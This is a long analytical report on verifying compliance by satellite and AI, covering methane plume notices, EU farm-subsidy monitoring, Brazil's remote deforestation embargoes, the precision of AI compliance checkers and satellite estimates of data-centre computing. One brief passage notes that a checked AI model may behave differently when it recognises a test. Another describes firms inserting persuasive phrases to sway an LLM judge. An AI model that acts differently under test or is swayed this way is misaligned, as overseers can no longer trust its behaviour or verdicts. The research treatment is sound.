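The objections that would remain are also the ones the industry has pressed hardest since 2025. They seem to reflect what firms stand to lose from being found out more than the known error rates. A lobby worried mainly about errors would focus on weak points in the evidence, such as estimates just above 100 kilograms an hour, crowded oilfields where the notice may reach the wrong firm, and notifiers that understate their uncertainty. It would ask for a second image or a higher threshold. Some earlier requests did address errors, including the call for EPA to act as gatekeeper. But AXPC's 2025 request to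 abolish the program or make it voluntary would also protect firms whose leaks are real.

A firm with nothing to hide could believe every satellite image and still fear detection and oppose the program. Suppose 90% of notices concern real plumes at the right site, and half of those releases come from malfunctioning equipment, about the share that Cusworth's team estimated in the Permian Basin. Then only 45% of notices would lead to broken equipment. Firms that received the other notices would pay for an investigation, and might see their names published, without having anything to repair.

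A survey could separate these motives better than lobbying records can. It could show operators the same plume image over a site like their own and randomly vary whether the report came from their contractor, EPA or a campaign group, and whether it led to a private message, a public listing or a fine. If operators rated the image as less reliable when a fine was attached, their stated doubts about the measurement would partly reflect the penalty.

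## What happened when other environmental rules were policed by machine?

Satellite enforcement has gone further in farming and forestry than in methane, mainly because the authorities can usually tell who owns the land and the law lets them withhold something valuable. The European Union checks farm subsidies with satellite images and lets farmers respond to a warning before it cuts their payments. Brazil's environmental agency blocks the use of illegally cleared land first and hears the owner afterwards. Researchers have found that satellite-guided enforcement in Brazil reduces deforestation, but landowners have taken their objections to Congress, where the dispute is mostly about whether the agency should hear owners before blocking their land.

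### Farm subsidies in the European Union

The EU's common agricultural policy pays farmers largely by the hectare. To claim, a farmer marks each field on a digital map and declares what grows there. Some payments also depend on work such as mowing a meadow by a set date. Inspectors used to check these claims in person. They made about 900,000 visits a year but reached only about 5% of applicants, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Auditors look at new imaging technologies for monitoring the CAP* (2019).

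Since 2018 the national agencies that pay EU farm subsidies have been able to use images from the EU's Sentinel satellites instead of farm visits. An Italian agency was the first to do so, in the province of Foggia, and 15 agencies were using the method in 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Better use must be made of new technologies to monitor climate-related requirements*. Satellite monitoring now operates across the EU and can confirm that a farmer is eligible without a visit, according to Agence Europe's *Positive report from European Commission on delivery model for 2023-2027 CAP*.

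The software follows each field through the season. A common measure is the vegetation index, which compares near-infrared light, which healthy leaves reflect strongly, with red light, which they absorb:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{red}}$$

If standing grass reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light, the index is 0.80. If the mown field reflects 30% and 10%, it falls to 0.50. A meadow whose index never drops before the deadline probably wasn't mown. Cattle can lower the index too, so a drop doesn't prove that the farmer mowed.

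Small fields are harder to judge. At Sentinel-2's finest resolution of 10 metres, a field 30 metres square covers the area of nine pixels, but if the field doesn't line up with the pixel grid, only four pixels lie wholly inside it. The pixels along the edges mix the crop with a hedge or a neighbour's land.

When the images don't match the declaration, the agency can warn the farmer, who can correct the claim, do the missing work or send a photograph tagged with its location. Staff can visit the field if doubt remains. A farmer who still loses money can appeal under national law.

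The EU-wide error rate is unclear, but the warning makes errors much less harmful. Suppose an agency monitors 100,000 farms, of which 3% break a rule, and the software catches 80% of those breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other farms. It would send 2,400 correct warnings and 1,940 false ones, so 55% of its warnings would be correct. Visits to a 5% sample with the same error rates would wrongly accuse 97 farms. Checking every farm produces 20 times as many false flags, which would be intolerable if each one cut a payment but may be acceptable if each one takes a farmer ten minutes and a photograph to correct.

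Farmers also have a strong reason to answer, since they may lose some of the money they applied for if they don't. Most methane notices carry no such risk, which probably explains part of the low response to them. It is harder to establish how much the warnings have improved compliance, because a count of penalties would miss a farmer who mows a week late after a warning and so ends the season in compliance.

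Satellite monitoring of farms suits some rules better than others. *Greater use of new imaging technologies needed in agri-monitoring, say EU Auditors* (European Court of Auditors, 2020) reports that agencies had made slower progress in using it to check environmental and climate requirements than to check payments based on area. Satellite images can show whether somebody ploughed a meadow, but not how much fertiliser they spread on it.

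### How Brazil blocks cleared land

In Brazil, an embargo forbids farming or other commercial use of illegally cleared land, except for subsistence. The federal environmental agency, Ibama, has imposed some embargoes from satellite images since 2016 and has done so much more since 2023, partly because it has only 750 inspectors for the whole country, according to Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026).

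Ibama draws on two products of Brazil's space research institute. DETER provides frequent alerts of new clearing, and PRODES is a yearly map on which specialists outline the clearings by eye. People therefore do much of the detecting, and computers help them match the results to other records. The environment ministry sent the Senate a description of the process in Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima's *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (2026), a letter that encloses a technical note by Ibama. For the embargoes that it imposes on many properties at once, Ibama:

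- takes the outline of each clearing from PRODES;
- checks a federal database, Sinaflor, for a permit to clear that land;
- overlays the rural registry, in which landholders declare their own boundaries;
- checks the states' records of permits and embargoes;
- publishes the embargo in the official gazette and on a public map.

Methane enforcement has no good equivalent of the permit check, because a regulator usually needs the firm's own logs to learn whether a release was lawful. Ibama also has the advantage that about 90% of forest clearing in the Amazon is illegal, so an accusation about a real clearing would usually be right even before the permit check.

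Remote enforcement is also cheaper. Jair Schmitt, Ibama's director of environmental protection, told Mongabay that an agent in the field issues about two embargoes a day at a cost of 50 reais (about $10) a hectare, while an agent working remotely can issue ten at 3.54 reais a hectare. He put the total at about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, half of them remote. Mongabay's *Brazil Congress passes bill to bar use of Amazon deforestation satellite tool* (2026) gives figures for January to September 2025 that imply about 2,800 a year. Remote work is also safer for agents. In March 2025, about 30 people ambushed five agents in an Indigenous territory in Amazonas and set fire to their vehicle.

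### How often an embargo is wrong

Ibama defends its embargoes by citing the map's error rates. A study of PRODES in the state of Mato Grosso for 2014 found an overall accuracy of 94.5%, and another analysis found 7% omission and 1.5% inclusion. Inclusion usually means the share of mapped clearings that were not clearings, which would make the precision 98.5%. The UN's methane model has a precision of 31% before analysts check its flags. The difference is partly because a clearing stays where it is, so an interpreter can look at it again the next month.

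Those figures don't give the error rate of embargoes. An embargo can be wrong even when the clearing is real, if a permit is missing from the database, the boundary is in the wrong place or the outline includes land cleared lawfully years ago. Ibama's note lists 3,830 properties in five states under its collective embargoes, and only 28 are in Mato Grosso, where the accuracy study took place. If 1.5% of the 3,830 were mapping errors, about 57 properties would be under embargo for clearing that never happened, not counting mistakes about permits or boundaries.

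Ibama also cites the small share of registered properties it has embargoed, fewer than 2% in Acre and fewer than 0.5% in Pará, as proof that it aims precisely. These figures show only that embargoes are rare, since Ibama could embargo one property in 200 and be wrong about all of them. The share of embargoes lifted because of a factual mistake would be much better evidence.

### Objecting afterwards

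An owner can contest an embargo only once it is in force. Ibama argues that it can't identify every landholder first, because thousands of clearings appear each year and many occupants are unknown, and that occupants could sell the timber and plant pasture in the meantime. Brazilian law attaches the duty to restore the forest to the land, so an embargo can bind a property before anyone knows who cleared it, and can bind a later buyer who cleared nothing. Ibama imposes fines only after it has identified the offender and heard the defence.

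Ibama's case depends on the claim that an embargo is a precaution rather than a penalty. But in its technical note, the agency also defends the economic loss as a legitimate disincentive and says publicity is necessary to cut producers on illegally cleared land off from grain markets and bank credit. Wallace Lopes, who represents the agency's staff, told Mongabay that offenders usually pay less than 5% of the value of their fines and that embargoes are what worry them. If the embargo is the main punishment, a later hearing about the fine does little to protect the owner.

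After two hearings and a visit to Rondônia, a subcommittee of the Senate's agriculture committee called collective embargoes by public notice illegal and disproportionate in the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2025). Producers told it that when they asked Ibama to lift an embargo, they met vague refusals, unclear demands and long queues. Slaughterhouses use the public list of embargoes to refuse cattle, so an owner listed by mistake can lose sales until the request is settled. The senators were sympathetic to producers from the start, but slow review is a serious fault when embargoes take effect before owners can contest them.

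The courts have so far let the embargoes continue. On 13 October 2025 the Supreme Court suspended 22 lawsuits against them, and in November it clarified that the suspension also covered rulings already made in those cases. Ibama could go on imposing embargoes if it gave each owner a hearing, even if the hearing came afterwards. The interim order didn't settle whether collective embargoes are lawful or how accurate they are.

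Satellite evidence is much better established in Brazilian courts than methane images are in any court. The mapping network MapBiomas (2023) collected court decisions that accept satellite proof of environmental offences without a site visit. *O Judiciário está punindo desmatadores ilegais na Amazônia?* (Almeida, Brito and Farias, 2022) describes the civil suits that federal prosecutors have built on such proof since 2017. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the judiciary, issued guidance for judges on evidence that comes only from remote sensing in its *Protocolo para Julgamento de Ações Ambientais* (2023).

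### Did people stop clearing forest?

Deforestation in the Amazon has roughly halved since the start of 2023, while Ibama expanded remote embargoes. The timing alone is weak evidence that the embargoes worked, because the government also strengthened other kinds of enforcement. Ibama targeted its collective embargoes at municipalities with heavy recent clearing, for example at least 80 square kilometres in the latest year. Places picked after a bad year tend to improve anyway, just as many methane leaks stop even when nobody reads the notice.

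*Deterring Deforestation in the Amazon*, an economics paper later published in a journal as *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, uses cloud cover to get around this problem. DETER can't detect clearings under cloud, so inspectors are less likely to go to places that happened to be overcast. Comparing those places with less cloudy ones shows how much clearing enforcement prevents, provided the comparison accounts for rain and any other way clouds could be linked to clearing. The researchers found that monitoring and enforcement reduced deforestation and didn't just move it to neighbouring areas. The result covers alerts and enforcement in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of embargoes.

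Embargoes did much less to bring forest back. Silva and colleagues (2022) sampled 1,289 of 6,972 embargoes from 2008 to 2017 and used satellite images to see what was growing on the sites between 2017 and 2019. Only 13% of the area had revived, according to Down To Earth's *Embargoes helped revive only 13% forest area*, which reported that weak monitoring could explain why owners ignored the rules. An earlier study of 144 embargoes found 60% of the sites still used as pasture, 10% under crops and 30% regrowing.

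Most of those embargoes predate the remote ones, and banks and buyers may now enforce the list more strictly. Since 1 April 2026, lenders have had to use PRODES data when they grant rural credit, according to *PL restringe fiscalizações* (Grecchi and Gonçalves, 2026). Still, enforcement that deters new clearing can leave old clearings in use for years. Ibama could check embargoed land with the same satellites it uses to detect clearing, at little extra cost.

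### The fight over prior notice

In May 2026 Brazil's lower house passed a bill that would require Ibama to notify a landholder and allow time for an explanation before imposing an embargo based on remote detection. Observatório do Clima (2026), a campaign network that opposes the bill, explains that the final text has this requirement in place of an explicit ban on remote embargoes, though much of the press described the bill as a ban. The bill's sponsor, Lucio Mosquini, argued for it on grounds of due process. By August it had gone to a Senate committee, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2025).

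Marina Silva, a former environment minister, compared the bill to making a speeding fine valid only if an officer hands it over in person. The comparison is a good argument against compulsory site visits but a weaker one against prior notice, because a driver can usually contest a camera's finding before paying.

The harm from giving owners prior notice depends on which satellite product Ibama uses. If DETER detects a crew clearing five hectares a day and the owner gets 20 days to reply, another 100 hectares could disappear. A collective embargo based on the yearly PRODES map usually concerns land already cleared, so a few weeks' wait would mostly delay the owner's loss of credit and customers. Congress could let Ibama halt clearing at once but give owners a short time to reply before their land goes on the list that banks and slaughterhouses consult, though this would give real offenders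 a few more weeks of sales.

Other bills would go further in some respects. One that the lower house fast-tracked in July would limit embargoes on small farms and could give owners up to 24 months before they apply (Gonçalves, 2026, *Urgência de PL que flexibiliza sanções ambientais acende alerta*). In parts of Amazonas, a "small" farm can be 400 hectares. In September the Senate passed a bill that lifts economic penalties if the agency doesn't respond to a proposed settlement within 60 days (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Aprovadas regras que facilitam regularização de áreas rurais embargadas*). This would address the complaint about delay, but an understaffed agency could lose sound cases by missing the deadline.

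In November a Senate committee also approved a bill on AI in environmental protection that would require human supervision of decisions with legal effects, according to Senado Notícias' *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). The requirement would change little as long as specialists outline the clearings by hand, but it would matter if Ibama automated that work.

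### Methane, farms and forests compared

| | Methane notices | EU farm subsidies | Brazil's remote embargoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the signal independent of the inspected party? | Yes | The images are, but the photographs come from the farmer | Yes, though landholders draw their own boundaries |
| Is ownership registered? | Often incompletely | Yes, because the farmer has to claim | Partly, and some occupied public land has no identified holder |
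| Does a warning precede a penalty? | Yes, where there is any penalty | Yes | No, the embargo comes first |
| Does a legal duty back the finding? | In California, but under the federal program only if it resumes | Yes, as a condition of payment | Yes, since clearing needs a permit and the embargo binds at once |

All three systems use independent images, so the images can't explain why methane notices so often go unanswered. Differences in registration and legal force are more likely explanations, but two comparisons can't show which matters more, because European farmers face both. Brazil's experience suggests that a regulator can manage without a complete register if the consequences apply to the site. Gas buyers could copy the slaughterhouses and refuse gas from listed facilities, but gas from many wells mixes in the same pipeline, so they would need better records of where it came from.

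Brazil's practice of acting before the hearing is also poorly suited to methane. A warning can give a landowner time to finish clearing before the embargo arrives, but a gas producer who responds to one by fixing the valve stops the leak, even though the repair destroys the evidence.

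## What does an AI system need before it can verify compliance?

An AI system used to accuse firms of breaking rules needs evidence that the firms didn't produce, tests on cases with no violation, error rates that account for how many firms actually break the rule, and a second check that is prone to different errors. After a finding, a named person must be accountable for it, the firm needs a workable way to contest it, and the law must require the firm to respond. Methane detection meets the first condition well but the others only in part. AI that reads filings, contracts, code or logs is inexpensive to test, and its evidence doesn't disperse as a methane plume does, but the firm under inspection usually produced that evidence.

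| Condition | Methane detection | AI that checks documents |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from outside the firm | Yes for the plume, no for whether the release was allowed | Only if somebody else keeps the record |
| Tests that include clean cases | Few, with 37 readings when the gas was off | Cheap to run, but some tests contain only violations |
| Error rates at the real base rate | Published for the UN's model, unknown for notices | Rarely published |
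| Independent second check | At the UN, but the American rule didn't require one | Possible, but models that read the same extracts share their gaps |
| Answerable person | A certified notifier signs American notices | Possible if reviewers have enough time |
| Usable appeal | Weak, because the gas has gone | Easier, because the document remains |
| Duty to respond | In California, but suspended federally | Depends on the law |

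These conditions apply when a finding can cost a firm money or damage its reputation. A firm scanning its own contracts, like an oil company checking its own wells, can use a much less reliable tool.

Most writing on the subject is about how AI could help firms comply. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI will soon do much of the work of following regulations. It proposes that some laws take effect only once an official finds that a tool can check compliance cheaply and accurately. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), the law professor Paul Ohm expects the cost of compliance to fall close to zero. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also predicts better compliance, because computers would remove human error.

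O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators could inspect firms less often, or presume them compliant, if the firms use an approved tool properly. A firm's own tool would then become part of the regulator's evidence. Under their proposal, a firm that feeds the tool misleading information would not get this protection, but the regulator would need some way to detect that the information was misleading.

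### Evidence the firm didn't write

Operators can't alter the sunlight that a satellite measures. In New Mexico, an AI system that relied on operators' own reports would have missed nearly all of the methane plumes that satellites found. Satellites lose this advantage when the system has to determine whether a release was lawful, because the evidence is often in the firm's own maintenance logs.

A firm's own document is the best evidence when the rule governs the document itself. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, requires companies to tell users how they collect and use personal data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could check ten apps' privacy policies for these disclosures. The best result was an F1 score (which combines precision and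 recall) of 94%, against 48% for an older specialised tool. But a policy can contain every required disclosure even if the app sends data to places the policy doesn't mention.

Logs can be independent evidence if the inspected party doesn't control them. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated customer service in banking, healthcare and four other regulated fields. AI agents handled the requests while separate software recorded every message and action in a log that nobody could rewrite. The agents reached the right result in 69% of 840 runs, but in four-fifths of the successful runs they failed to follow a required procedure, such as giving the customer a legal notice. A regulator who saw only the results would have missed these failures.

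Regulators often have only the data that firms give them. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* notes that regulated firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated information. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes how the auditors rely on data from the firms they audit. The paper proposes that regulators fully examine a small random share of the audited systems, running each one alongside its developers.

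Random checks deter lying only if the penalty is large. If a regulator examines 2% of firms a year, a firm that submits false data for five years has about a 10% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed 50 times the yearly gain from lying for a firm to lose money by lying, on average. Records from the other side of a transaction, such as a bank's copy of a loan contract, would let the regulator check many more firms.

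### Tests with nothing to find

The blind tests of methane satellites had too few readings with the gas off to show how often analysts report a plume that isn't there. Tests on documents should be much easier, since 300 compliant contracts cost far less to collect than 300 satellite passes, but some researchers still leave the compliant cases out. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) contains 1,951 records of privacy violations in the code of 15 Android apps, with more than half from a single remote-access tool. The researchers chose spyware because its violations are unambiguous. Because every record is a violation, their test can show whether a model names the right article of the law, but not how often it would accuse an innocent developer. The labels could also be wrong, because a consent form elsewhere in the app might make the flagged code lawful.

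*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a better score. It pairs each faulty case with a similar clean one and subtracts the share of clean cases flagged from the share of faulty cases flagged, so a system that flags everything scores zero.

Researchers can also test a model by removing the rule, much as the methane testers turned off the gas. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, with labels based on enforcement texts. The four general-purpose models were right 90–92% of the time. Deleting the rule from the prompt changed only about 5% of the verdicts. Swapping in a rule from another field changed 8%, and turning "must" into "must not" changed 7%.

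The models may have learned the rules in training, or the case descriptions may have made the answers obvious. Sadhu and colleagues favour the second as the main explanation, because the models followed the rule closely in the few cases where deleting it had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Still, a system that gives the same verdict under the opposite rule may keep enforcing the old law after a legislature changes it.

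### Why 95% accuracy can mean 15% precision

Suppose a regulator uses an AI system to check 10,000 firms, of which 1% are breaking a rule. The system has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, so it flags 90 of the 100 violators and 495 of the 9,900 compliant firms. Only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. Yet the system classifies about 95% of all firms correctly, and its seller could truthfully advertise that figure.

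For the same reason, the UN's methane model was less precise at new sites, where plumes were rarer. Few tests of document-checking AI use a realistic base rate. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) tried to, using 10,841 sentences from patents, 5% of which broke the rules for patent texts. The system found every faulty sentence and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others.

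Yu and colleagues had an expert review the AI judge that graded their customer service logs. The expert upheld 83 of the judge's 87 failure verdicts, and the judge missed 10 of 93 real failures. But the comparison seems to cover 120 runs, only 27 of them without a failure, so the four wrong verdicts would mean a false positive rate of about 15%. The researchers also used these comparisons to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new logs.

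*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested seven language models on transaction records, a third of which were illicit. When given no examples, six of the seven models flagged nearly every record.

The table recalculates these results for a population in which 1% of cases are violations.

| Test | Violations in the test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
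| Patent sentences | 5% | 100% | 0.5% | 91% | 66% |
| Customer service logs | about 78% | 89% | about 15% | 95% | about 6% |
| Transaction records, six models | 33% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 33% | 1% |

High accuracy can also hide missed violations. Llama Guard, a safety filter and the fifth model that Sadhu and colleagues tested, labelled almost every case compliant. Its accuracy was 51% because about half of the cases were violations. In a population with 1% violators, the same labelling would be more than 97% accurate but would miss almost all of them.

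In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare five confidentiality agreements with 95 company guidelines, and the company's lawyers verified the correct answer for each of the 475 comparisons. With a plain prompt, the model was right 76% of the time, while calling every clause compliant would have been right 87% of the time. The model flagged far too many clauses, and its precision (the share of flags that were correct) was mostly between 15% and 50%.

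Low precision is already a familiar problem in finance. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a rule-based system for money-laundering alerts found 78% of the cases worth escalating, but only 18% of its flags were correct. A language model alone raised precision to 31% but found only 60% of those cases.

O'Keefe and Frazier include a sample law that relies on a tool to identify AI models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law's illustrative limits for the tool are a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 1%. If 1% of the models checked were of this kind, a tool at those limits would flag 99 models correctly and 99 wrongly in every 10,000. The limits are also hard to verify. To be reasonably sure that the tool missed fewer than 1% of such models, testers would need it to catch about 300 in a row, and it would be dangerous for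 that many to exist.

### A second check with different mistakes

A second check can remove most of the false flags in the example. If the regulator sends all 585 flagged firms to another checker with the same recall and false positive rate, and its errors are unrelated to the first checker's, it will flag 81 of the 90 violators and about 25 of the 495 compliant firms.

| | Violators flagged | Compliant firms flagged | Correct flags |
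|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Second check with independent errors | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Second check that repeats the errors | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The independent check costs nine real violators, which is a small price for removing 470 false accusations. Most second checks fall between the two extremes. If the second checker confirms a share *s* of the false flags and still catches 90% of the violators, then

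$$\text{precision} = \frac{81}{81 + 495\,s}$$

If the second checker accepts half of the false flags (*s* = 0.5), precision is only 25%. Precision exceeds 50% only when *s* is below about 0.16, so the checker must reject at least five of every six false flags.

UN analysts review the model's methane detections, but they rely partly on the same map as the model. The obvious equivalent for documents is to have several language models check them, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) both found that different models often make the same mistakes. Even models with unrelated weaknesses will all miss evidence they aren't given.

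Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, measured that effect in 15,600 annual reports by American companies. Four models looked for loan covenants with a numerical limit, such as a promise to keep debt below four times earnings. They all read the same extracts, which were selected by fixed keyword rules and typically made up 12% of a document. Gun then had other AI models read a sample of the filings in full. The full reading confirmed a limit in 138 of the 140 filings where all four models had found one. It also found a limit in 16 of the 220 filings where all four had found none, or about 5% after weighting.

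All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they were given and which kinds of clause they had to record. Gun estimates that all four models missed the limit in one in eight filings that had one. In this task, agreement among the models was good evidence that a limit existed but weaker evidence that there was none. To find out what its system misses, a regulator would have to read a random sample of the filings that the system didn't flag.

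Requiring several models to agree can also discard real violations. When Aryal and colleagues asked the two models to find contradictions in the privacy policies, using two prompts each, only 18 of the 120 reported contradictions were real. Only three of the 18 were found by more than one combination of model and prompt, so requiring two combinations to agree would have discarded the other 15. It is probably better for the second checker to examine each flagged passage than to search the whole document again and compare lists. It should also see something new, such as the full contract, an earlier version or the other party's copy.

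### Who answers for the accusation?

Notifiers in the American methane program had a reason to be careful, because they signed their notices and could lose their certification. A regulator can just as easily have someone sign an AI finding, but giving that person enough time to check it is harder. If a lawyer needs two hours per flag, the 585 flags in the example take 1,170 hours, or 13 hours for each real violator. If an independent second check comes first, 106 flags remain, and they take 212 hours. An agency that skips the second check and has only 200 hours will give each flag about 20 minutes, and the lawyer's signature will then be little assurance that the finding is right.

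Aithos tests whether AI models follow EU law. Three AI judges apply the legal text, and then experts, including lawyers, overrule the verdicts they disagree with. A reviewer's power to overrule a verdict matters more than their signature on it, and a regulator could usefully publish the share of verdicts that reviewers overrule.

The reviewer also needs to see why the system raised the flag. Sadhu and colleagues found that a model can cite a rule that made no difference to its verdict. Malik and colleagues avoid much of this problem by having the language model answer only narrow questions about the contract, such as whether the deadline for confirming a conversation in writing is ten days or less. An ordinary logic program then applies the company's rule to the answers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 93%, and a reviewer can check each answer against the clause that supports it.

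### An appeal that can change the result

The clearest advantage that document-checking AI has over satellites is that both sides of a dispute can examine the same evidence. A contract or filing still exists when a firm objects, whereas methane disperses before the firm can contest a notice.

An AI system may reach different verdicts on the same document. Malik and colleagues ran each check ten times at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. With ordinary prompts, the share of decisions that were right all ten times was seven to nine percentage points lower than the share right on a single run. With their divided system, the gap was only 1.3 points. A firm could therefore fail one check and pass the next with the same contract. To make an appeal fair, the regulator should save the exact version of the model and its instructions, give the firm the flagged passage and the rule, and let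 the firm rerun the check.

Secrecy can defeat all of this. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The company keeps the formula secret, so defendants can't fully examine or challenge their scores. A score is also harder to contest than a flag on a contract, because a prediction about a person can't be checked against a clause.

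### When a firm must reply

Many methane notices go unanswered, whereas European farmers who ignore a satellite warning risk losing part of their subsidy. Better AI cannot supply that incentive to respond, but many documents already carry one, because a regulator can refuse an incomplete filing and a bank can refuse a loan.

A duty to respond is fair only if most of the accusations are right. If a reply costs a firm $2,000, the 495 wrongly flagged firms in the example would spend $990,000 in total, or $11,000 for every violator the system found. After an independent second check, the 25 firms still wrongly flagged would spend about $50,000 in total. The duty should therefore begin after the second check, unless delay would let the harm continue, as it can with a gas leak.

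Replies also produce the data that a regulator needs to calculate precision, a source that EPA gave up when it suspended its methane program.

### Is methane an easy case?

Methane may be a poor guide to verifying compliance with other rules, because the gas is either present or absent, while many rules require judgment. Britain's financial regulator, for example, requires firms to "deliver good outcomes" for retail customers, which no instrument can measure.

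The objection holds for the plume but not for the accusation, which also depends on whether the release was lawful. But the research on language models supports the critic's main point.

- In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1 extracted yes-or-no facts from Polish procurement appeal rulings with an average F1 score of 97%. Nearly all the models did worst at working out whether the allegations had been dismissed, with scores of 85–90%.
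- Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested a model on invented advertisements for cryptoassets. It was right 96% of the time on whether an advertisement was "fair, clear and not misleading", but only 74% of the time on good outcomes.

Firms can also game an AI system's judgment by adding text meant to sway it. A methane producer can evade satellites too, by venting at night, but it can't disguise a plume with words. When Sarkar added phrases such as "Client can absorb a total loss" to advertisements that broke the good-outcomes rule, the model's accuracy on them fell to 27%. The set was small, with 28 doctored texts across both principles, and Sarkar wrote the labels alone. A second model from another developer agreed with the first on the doctored texts barely more often than chance, so a regulator running both would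 at least have known that something was wrong.

Human experts also disagree about such rules. For *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 120 extracts of technical documents for fictional AI products. Three people with legal training rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and one extract received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was within one point of the middle of the three human scores on 113 of the 120 extracts.

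A model may be as reliable as another expert on the panel, but there is no equivalent of a metered gas release to test whether the panel is right. Models can also err mostly in one direction. The older o3 mini was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the extracts and stricter on only 2%, so a regulator using it as a first filter would miss many violations. Newer models will probably make fewer such errors, but they can't settle questions where the law is still unclear.

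*Code-as-Auditor* (2026) gets closer to a known truth by taking some of its labels from a privacy regulator's decisions. But a regulator mostly decides cases it has chosen to pursue, so its files probably include few compliant firms. A better test would have several officials decide the same cases without seeing the AI's verdict. The regulator could then publish both how often the AI disagrees with the officials and how often the officials disagree with one another.

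Lawmakers can also replace a judgment with a measurement, as the US methane rule did with its emission threshold. That makes verification much easier, but the threshold treats brief lawful releases the same as neglected leaks. Where a rule can't be reduced to a number without losing distinctions like this, AI can find the relevant passages and check the facts, and an official should decide whether the firm broke the rule.

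## What changes when the party being checked is an AI system?

Checking an AI developer is partly like checking an oil firm, because a large data centre is visible from space. Satellite images give outsiders a rough idea of how much computing a site can do, but can't show which model the developer is training there or whether the training breaks a rule. That information is in the developer's own records, and the developer usually decides who sees them. When inspectors use one AI model to check another's behaviour, both models may make the same mistakes, and the model being checked may behave differently when it recognises a test.

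### Estimating a data centre's computing power from space

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. The research group Epoch AI counts that equipment in commercial satellite images and works backwards to the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the two steps as

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling units} \times \text{capacity per unit}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

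$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{other overheads}}$$

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers themselves. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor space and the number and width of its fans. The overheads allow for everything else that uses power or gives off heat.

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye applied this method in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* to a campus in Inner Mongolia run by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because it has too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The cooling equipment on four buildings in the other zones would support 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch cuts such figures by about a quarter because 76% of racks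 in the district are reportedly occupied. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, together accounting for 170 megawatts.

The evidence that a building is running is indirect. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured ghosts in the image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies partly on these ghosts to date when each building started running. Epoch also looked for cars parked outside and water vapour over the towers.

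To estimate the number of chips from power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit of comparison (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

The main conclusion holds despite the wide interval. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which has an estimated 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. At the top of the interval, Horinger would still have only 13%.

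The estimate depends much more on which chips the site is assumed to use, which no image can confirm. Colossus 2 gets about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt because it uses newer Nvidia chips. If Horinger secretly ran the same chips on its 170 megawatts, it would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the estimate, with no visible difference in its roofs.

### How good is the method?

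Epoch had exact cooling figures for two sites, and its estimates nearly matched both. For a Google building in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost the same as the capacity listed in a permit. At sites where Epoch had some other reference figure, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch expects four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

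These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch tuned the model on the same reference data. Two exact comparisons are also a very small test. In the worst known error, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers in an image of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for one building.

The method also provides little information about sites that nobody has found. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. It finds most sites through news reports, permits and company announcements, and a government hiding a data centre would avoid these. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of chips.

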